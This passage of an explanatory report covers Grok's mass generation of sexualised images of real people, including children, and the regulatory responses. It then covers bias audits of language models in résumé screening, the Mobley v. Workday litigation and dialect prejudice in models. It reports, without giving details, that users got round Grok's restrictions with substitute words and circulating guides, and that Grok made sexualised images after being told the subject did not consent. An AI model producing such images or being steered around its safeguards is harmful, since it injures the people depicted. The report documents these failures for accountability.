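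The newspaper ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and journalists checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader definition that included men and children. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images, about 65%, as sexualised and extrapolated that to roughly three million of all 4.6 million images, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

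The figure for children rests on far fewer pictures. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and each sampled image represents about 230 on X, which gives the widely quoted estimate of 23,000 over 11 days. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages would add to the uncertainty.

Both counts classify images by what they show, not by whether the subject consented, so neither total is a count of illegal images. The Center counted swimwear as revealing clothing, which would include Musk's own bikini picture. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports a separate study by the research group AI Forensics, which covered 50,000 posts from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images. The three groups used different definitions and dates, but all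 found that sexualised images were a large part of what people used the feature for.

Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of real people, existed before Grok. Conger and colleagues compare X with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Visitors had to seek out that site, whereas Grok posted its images in public replies, where the people pictured and their acquaintances could see them.

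xAI added restrictions in stages. On 8 January 2026 it limited image creation on X to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. On 14 January X said that nobody could any longer use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The new rule relied partly on blocking by location, and the next morning people could reportedly still make swimwear pictures of real people in the UK, France and Belgium, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but supplied leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

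The January restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images in private. Diciu reported in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that X also continued to let people post pictures from the app. In June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician on Grok's website, and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

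### What the law already prohibited

Unlike most chatbot insults, some of these images were plainly illegal. British law has covered computer-made indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children since 1994. By 2025, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent was also a crime in Britain. Creating such an image, or asking someone to create it, became an offence only on 6 February 2026, under a 2025 act, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). So during the surge, a British user who asked Grok to undress a colleague may have committed no offence until the picture appeared in public, which on X usually happened immediately.

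The UK's Online Safety Act puts duties on platforms as well as users. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.

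The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X had published three annual risk reports and none of them mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports, whether as part of X or as a related system, because it is so closely integrated with X.

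These laws mostly regulate platforms that distribute content and are less suited to companies that generate it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, decided on 3 February 2026 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on whether it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore examine what X had done about pictures on its network, but had much less power over xAI, which had built the generator.

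### The investigations so far

Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January 2026. It audited X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. By October it had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the child-access part of the case to focus on illegal content. The October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open, with no provisional finding against X. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to have the site blocked.

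Two data protection regulators are investigating whether X had any right to process people's photographs in this way. Britain's ICO (2026), which is also investigating xAI, announced its investigations on 3 February, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its inquiry on 17 February. Neither appears to have published a decision.

The European Commission began its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform, and said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that some of those risks "seem to have materialised". Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December 2026. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in late 2025 was for other breaches, including one involving the blue checkmarks on accounts. X has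 asked an EU court to annul the fine, and the US government has backed X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press, 2026).

French police searched X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026). After India's technology ministry issued a warning, officials said X had "accepted its mistake" and promised stronger safeguards, BABL AI reported in *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok*. California's Department of Justice also opened an investigation, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*.

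After more than nine months, the British, Irish and EU regulators have not publicly announced any penalty over the images. The prospect of penalties may still matter. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Clubic.

### xAI's defence and the critics' reply

Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal because its operating principle is to obey the laws of each country or state. He said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes produces something unexpected, and that the company then fixes the bug. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Musk also accused the British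 government of wanting to suppress free speech.

The argument about users has some merit. People have long made fake nudes with photo-editing software, and few would prosecute the software company. Cracking down on X would also leave most of the problem untouched, because most of this harm is on small, often offshore sites, according to Shultz and colleagues. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women, about one in six of the women members, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, although only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

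Unlike photo-editing software, Grok published the images from its maker's own account. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the *New York Times* that earlier undressing tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Hacking does not explain the millions of images that users made with short, plain requests.

The promise to obey local law is also weak because the legality of a picture of an adult in underwear often depends on consent, which usually can't be determined from the photograph or the request. A system that refuses only what is clearly illegal will therefore allow a lot of abuse. The practical alternative is a rule broader than the law, such as refusing to put any real person in revealing clothing. X announced this rule on 14 January, although it also stops people from editing their own holiday photographs.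 Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even after users had said explicitly that the subject did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### Choice or inability

The image surge seems to have resulted mainly from xAI's commercial choices. The company had promoted a "spicy mode" for its image and video generators. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) notes that rival products such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo had safeguards against intimate images that Grok seems to have lacked. Restricting the feature to subscribers cut the volume quickly, and xAI could have done that on the first day. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users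 in the last quarter and concludes that the guardrails "were removed, or never built".

xAI lacked the technical means to prevent some of the problems that remained after January. Users found substitutes for forbidden words, the location blocking did not always work, and any image model that can draw people can probably be made to draw them undressed. Other developers face these limits too, but technical limits do not explain why xAI left its own app and website out of the restrictions.

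Nobody has shown that xAI wanted the antisemitic posts, and the most likely explanation is carelessness by a company that had already decided it wanted an edgier chatbot. xAI removed the fault in under a day, although American law protects most such speech. The image feature ran for more than a week before xAI imposed any significant restriction, although some of the pictures broke criminal law in several countries. The strength of the law therefore does not explain why xAI fixed the posts faster. The fault behind the posts was easier to fix, because xAI could do so by deleting some old instructions, and the company had little to lose, whereas the image feature was popular. On 6 January, in the middle of the surge in images, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, though without mentioning the images.

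That complicates the argument that companies train their models to be inoffensive because offensive products don't sell. The argument works when the user is harmed, but when users enjoy the product and somebody else is harmed, a company can have a commercial incentive to keep it offensive.

The EU has since tried to change that incentive. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The political agreement also covered systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Regulators applying the ban to a general-purpose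 image generator will have to decide which failures its developer could reasonably have prevented. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition before it had enforced its existing rules.

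## Race and sex bias in résumé screening

### Title VII and the four-fifths guideline

American law on hiring discrimination is decades older than the law on deepfakes and much more detailed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse people jobs because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A manager who throws away applications from Black candidates commits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. To win such a case, an applicant generally has to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, and employers rarely state that intent in writing.

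Duke Power in North Carolina had openly confined Black workers to its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in its operating departments. When Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new employees outside the labour department to pass two general aptitude tests and hold a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. White employees hired without diplomas before these rules were doing the same jobs well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII also forbids requirements like these unless the employer can show that they relate to the job.

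Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The law firm Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule would exclude more women than men, so it is legal only if the business needs it. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. It suits software, which has no intent, because an applicant does not have to prove intent. The applicant has to identify a practice and show that it causes a disparity, and the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary. Even then, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

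The statute doesn't define how big a disparity has to be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It uses a ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most successful group

Suppose 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants pass a screening test. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. This is below four-fifths, or 0.80, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact. If 50% of the women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.83, and the agencies would probably not have questioned the test.

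The four-fifths guideline works badly for very small and very large applicant pools. An employer who hires three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would have made it 1. In a very large pool, even a ratio of 0.95 can be very unlikely to arise by chance. The guidelines allow for this, and let agencies act on smaller differences that are significant both statistically and in practice.

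### Experiments with invented applicants

Employers rarely explain rejections, so economists test for hiring bias by sending out fictitious résumés of equal quality under different names and counting the replies. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known of these experiments in 2004, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put that gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%, an impact ratio of roughly 0.67.

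Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. According to Gao and colleagues, the study found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names among applications to the same employer for the same occupation. The study's own headline figure was 2.1 points.

Better qualifications do not seem to remove the bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an experiment in which Black candidates with degrees from universities such as Harvard and Stanford got only as many callbacks as White candidates from much less selective ones. In all these studies, a distinctively Black name may also suggest a poorer family, so some of the gap could reflect class.

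Software companies promised that automated screening would be more objective. Amazon trained an experimental screening tool on ten years of the company's own résumés. As Webster recounts, the tool learned to mark down any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon eventually abandoned it. The tool had learned which résumés went with success at a company that had mostly hired men, without anyone telling it to prefer men.

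Language models usually learn from an enormous amount of text in which names, jobs and social groups occur together, rather than from one company's hiring records. Developers then train them to be inoffensive. It's hard to guess which influence will be stronger when a model evaluates a résumé.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of résumés

Gao and colleagues had fourteen language models act as employers. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Only the names differed, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White.

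The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The model saw one candidate at a time, so it could not compare candidates. They set the models to always give their most likely answer, which removes most of the randomness. For the sex test, they compared men with women of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs.

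The table shows differences in callback rates in percentage points. A positive number means the rate was higher for White-coded names than for Black-coded names, or for men than for women, and a negative number means the reverse. "ns" marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
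| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | no result |
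| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo behaved much like the human employers and was the only model to favour White names or men. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no clear racial gap, and either favoured women or showed no clear sex gap. Only GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap on either test.

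Only the pairs in which a model gave different answers tell us anything about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 1,396 pairs, accepting the White-coded candidate alone 953 times and the Black-coded candidate alone 443 times. The race gap is the difference between those counts divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

If race had made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should have split close to 698 on each side, with a typical deviation of around 19. The observed deviation of 255 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini's split of 871 to 904 is well within the range expected from chance.

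Testing fourteen models also raises the risk of a false positive. If none were biased, the chance that at least one would show a significant gap at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. When Gao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, the race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the sex gap for Gemma were no longer significant. Seven of the thirteen later models still clearly favoured Black names, and nine of the twelve with results on sex favoured women.

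GPT-5.4-mini showed no overall gap, but it still treated the two candidates differently in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of them, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences went in both directions about equally, so individual applicants may still have been rejected because of their names. Some of the differences may be noise, since hosted models can vary slightly even at this setting. Gao and colleagues didn't compare two White-coded names, which would have shown how many of the differences have nothing to do with race.

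### Did alignment reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a prejudice in its pretraining data, that later post-training overcorrected it, and that developers have since moved towards neutrality. This explanation is plausible and fits the change within OpenAI's own models, but Gao and colleagues did not test it. They could have compared models before and after post-training, as the studies of toxicity did, but they included no base models.

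Their evidence that bias used to favour White names also comes from a single 2023 model, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. Alignment training alone therefore can't fully explain the shift, and something about the training must have changed. Even the recent pattern is uneven. Of two Llama models that Meta released four months apart, the smaller had the largest racial gap of any model tested, and the larger had no clear gap.

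The researchers also cite as support a correlation between favouring Black names and favouring women, which would suggest a common cause. On their published figures, the correlation is about 0.31 across thirteen models but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the positive relationship depends entirely on one old model.

GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test, although the postings and instructions were the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also date Claude Haiku 4.5 a year too early, an error that doesn't affect the general pattern.

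If developers were deliberately correcting for hiring bias, they corrected more for what the public thinks of as bias than for what Title VII prohibits. The statute also protects White people and men, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that they need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. A screener that prefers Black applicants by three points is therefore as hard to defend as one that prefers White applicants by the same margin. Gao and colleagues say much the same about fairness.

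### A significant gap can pass the four-fifths test

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of all candidates in the race test, roughly 92.1% of those with White-coded names and 89.9% of the others. Its impact ratio was about 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold, although the gap was statistically significant. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about 25% of candidates in the sex test, roughly 27.9% of women and 22.1% of men. Its ratio was 0.79, so it would narrowly fail to meet the threshold, with men disadvantaged. It is the only model in the study that fails in either test.

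The callback rate matters because the guideline is based on the ratio between groups' rates. If GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted 8% of candidates on average with the same gap of 2.12 points, the ratio would have been 0.77. An employer with a thousand applicants for one job would not interview 910 of them, so it would want a much stricter filter. A yes-or-no test can't show whether the racial gap would shrink or grow as the filter tightened.

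The relative gap in the same results is larger when measured by rejections rather than acceptances. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10.1% of Black-coded candidates and 7.9% of White-coded ones, so a Black-coded name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

A test that changes only the name is also closer to a test for disparate treatment than for disparate impact. An employer that passes the four-fifths guideline still may not count race against anyone, however slightly. A model that ignored names completely could fail the guideline with real applicants, because their schools, postcodes and career breaks differ, and those differences can stand in for race or sex. Gao and colleagues removed such differences by design, so their study is good at detecting a reaction to names but can't detect the kind of problem the Supreme Court found at Duke Power.

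The models also saw only the job's employer, title, location and posting date, not its description. Most were small, cheap versions, though this is realistic because a company screening thousands of résumés has reason to choose one.

### Other audits and two failed remedies

Webster's review describes two studies that used different methods and found different patterns. Wilson and Caliskan found that models preferred résumés with White-associated names in 85% of tests, and that Black men fared worst. They tested embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how similar the lists are. Those models don't write answers, and developers have little reason to train them to behave the way chatbots do. An and colleagues found that several leading chatbots gave women higher scores but gave Black men lower ones. A test that reports race and sex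 separately can miss the lower scores for Black men.

An earlier attempt to repeat the Emily and Greg experiment on language models detected no bias. Gao and colleagues point out that it used real résumés that differed in education and experience, which would make a small effect of the name hard to see.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, studied pay as well as hiring. They gave seven models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, the same 120 real résumés under many names. In separate questions, they asked each model to rate the candidate's qualifications, decide whether to hire them and propose a salary. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models offered women less money. The pay gap over all industries was under three cents on the dollar. It was largest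 for one model hiring consultants, which offered women 89 cents for each dollar offered to men.

All of these models were out by the end of 2023, and on the whole they already favoured women in hiring, which is hard to reconcile with a reversal between 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5-turbo may have been unusual, or the result may depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When asked about salary, the models showed a bias against women that the hiring questions had not revealed, and Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that their questions still missed deeper, implicit biases.

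They also tried to reduce bias with two instructions that any employer could add to a prompt. The first told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly, and the second asked it to give reasons. Neither consistently reduced bias, and with one of them a Llama model became up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

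Their way of scoring these remedies is questionable. They defined bias as one minus the p-value, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. With enough questions, even a trivial difference scores close to 1. The score therefore measures how certain a difference is rather than how large, and a prompt that halved a pay gap might hardly change the score. Still, nothing in their results suggests that an employer can fix a biased screener by prompting it to be fair.

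Specialised hiring software may do better. Webster cites a study of about 400,000 candidates that one commercial platform assessed for 26 employers. The impact ratios were 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. The platform's developers treated fairness as a constraint while building the models instead of asking for it afterwards. However, people connected with the platform wrote the study, so the figures need independent confirmation.

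In Webster's own audit of eight AI platforms, several that looked fairly unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A screener that gives every candidate 7 out of 10 has a perfect impact ratio, so an employer who checks only for bias could buy a product that cannot identify qualified candidates.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls the case the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind such tools. Workday denies the allegations.

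Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday argued that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she accepted that it might be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Under this ruling, an applicant may be able to sue the vendor directly instead of separately suing each of a hundred employers that did not write the software.

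Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. She pointed to the number of rejections and their timing. Some came outside business hours and less than an hour after Mobley applied, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

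The timing is decent evidence that a machine made the decisions, but the number of rejections is weaker evidence of bias. At a callback rate of 6.5%, about the rate for Black names in Boston and Chicago, about one applicant in 830 would be rejected from all of 100 jobs. At a rate of 3%, it would be one in 21. These figures assume that each application is independent. If the same software reads the same résumé for a hundred employers, it could give the same bad score every time, which would make a long run of rejections much more likely for someone of any race. It would also make any bias in the software more harmful, since the applicant could not escape it by applying elsewhere.

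In May 2025 Lin let the case proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants over 40. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she held that these applicants all share the central question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The race claim has not reached the collective-action stage. After asking permission in November 2025, Mobley's lawyers added new plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination.

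Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. The company told HR Dive (2026) that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would be a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but it is a weak answer to disparate impact, because a rule can have a disparate impact without mentioning race, as Duke Power's diploma rule did.

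The most useful evidence may stay private. The plaintiffs asked for the data from Workday's bias tests of its software, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, since Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday did not control it, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

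On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's civil rights law, even for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She let one plaintiff argue that the software treats signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

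In the latest order, issued in early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she thought an appeal would not end the case any sooner. After more than three years, the court has decided who can be sued and under which laws, but it has made no finding that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

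### Washington gives up on disparate impact

The federal government was abandoning disparate impact while private plaintiffs were relying on it. On 23 April 2025, three months before his order on "woke AI", President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and issued an opinion that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion. The 1978 guidelines were a main target, according to the law firm Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*.

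The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pushed employers into racial discrimination, because an employer who can be liable for unequal results, whatever its intentions, has an incentive to choose people by race until the results are equal. That incentive is real, and a developer might respond to it by tuning a screener to equalise callbacks by race. But an employer with unequal results can instead defend the test as job-related or find a better one, and the 1991 law that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also forbids adjusting test scores by race.

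The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that Title VII is unchanged and people can still bring private lawsuits. Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Employers that stop may miss a problem that a private plaintiff later finds, but those that change a tool because of test results may face accusations of acting on race.

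The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, although other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workforce. They include the kind that the magistrate judge had ordered Workday to produce less than two months earlier, so future plaintiffs may have fewer such reports to request.

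This retreat matters more for software than for human managers. A plaintiff can question a manager about motives and search the manager's emails, but can't do the same with a language model. An employer who bought the model in good faith can also truthfully deny any intention to discriminate. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed in 2024, and his remaining federal claims depend on disparate impact.

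### New York's audits and Europe's delay

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, which could reveal a bias against Black men in particular. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a figure of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though anyone suing under Title VII could use that figure as evidence. The audit also doesn't have to show that the tool can pick good candidates, which was Webster's complaint.

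The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to assess whether the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, and monitor them afterwards. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments that introduced the ban on "nudification" apps postponed them to 2 December 2027. In the meantime, existing equality law still forbids indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact. To use that law, an applicant first has to find out that software was involved. Claims Journal cites the same difficulty as one reason so few Americans have sued, although surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use such tools.

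## Dialect prejudice and the associations that training leaves behind

Most résumé audits signal an applicant's race through a name. Developers know about that test and can train for it. The way people write can also suggest their race, and an employer can't delete it from a cover letter as easily as a name. Researchers call a model's bias explicit when it appears in answers to direct questions about a named group, and implicit when it appears only indirectly, in word associations, reactions to a dialect or decisions about people.

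### The same message in two dialects

African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, has its own grammar. In "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", "be" marks something that happens regularly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 tweets in this dialect and their translations into standard American English. They also compared separate sets of tweets in the two dialects that differed in content. The prompts never mentioned race. Each contained a tweet and a phrase for the model to continue, such as "a person who says this tends to be".

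The method comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. For the paired tweets, the score for an adjective is:

association = average of log(P(adjective after African American English) / P(adjective after standard English))

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after a tweet in African American English and 0.2% after its translation. The ratio is 2, and the score is its logarithm, about 0.69. A score of zero would mean the dialect made no difference. Because the score is relative, an adjective can score highly even if the model would rarely apply it to anyone.

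Hofmann and colleagues tested language models with adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies published between 1933 and 1969 in which American students chose traits to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which the students of 1933 and 1951 had also chosen for African Americans. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the prompt named African Americans, but all negative when only the dialect differed.

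The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or psychologist. In an imaginary criminal trial, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The only evidence about each defendant was a short text, so no conviction was justified. The difference shows that dialect affected the answers, but it doesn't show what would happen in a real trial.

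A general bias against unusual spelling or regional speech does not seem to explain the results. Hofmann and colleagues tested text with random errors and Appalachian English, and neither accounted for the stereotypes.

The effect of human feedback was tested by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the top adjectives for them rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. When only dialect indicated race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. Human feedback therefore widened the gap between explicit and implicit bias by making the explicit answers more favourable, without clearly changing the implicit ones. Larger models also showed less explicit but more implicit bias.

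Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people who filter training data or rate answers recognise open racism but rarely think about dialect. Common preference datasets had no examples to teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Linguists had documented this prejudice in people decades earlier, but developers had no accepted test for it, and outside researchers had to find it in models already on sale.

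### Changing the post-training

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves, applying three methods to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. Two of them, DPO and ORPO, train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third, RLOO, uses a reward model, as InstructGPT did.

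None of the methods changed the overall pattern of implicit associations much, though they changed explicit associations more. The original Llama 3 implicitly linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to standard English. Mistral, a French model, started with a different pattern, which DPO also left largely unchanged.

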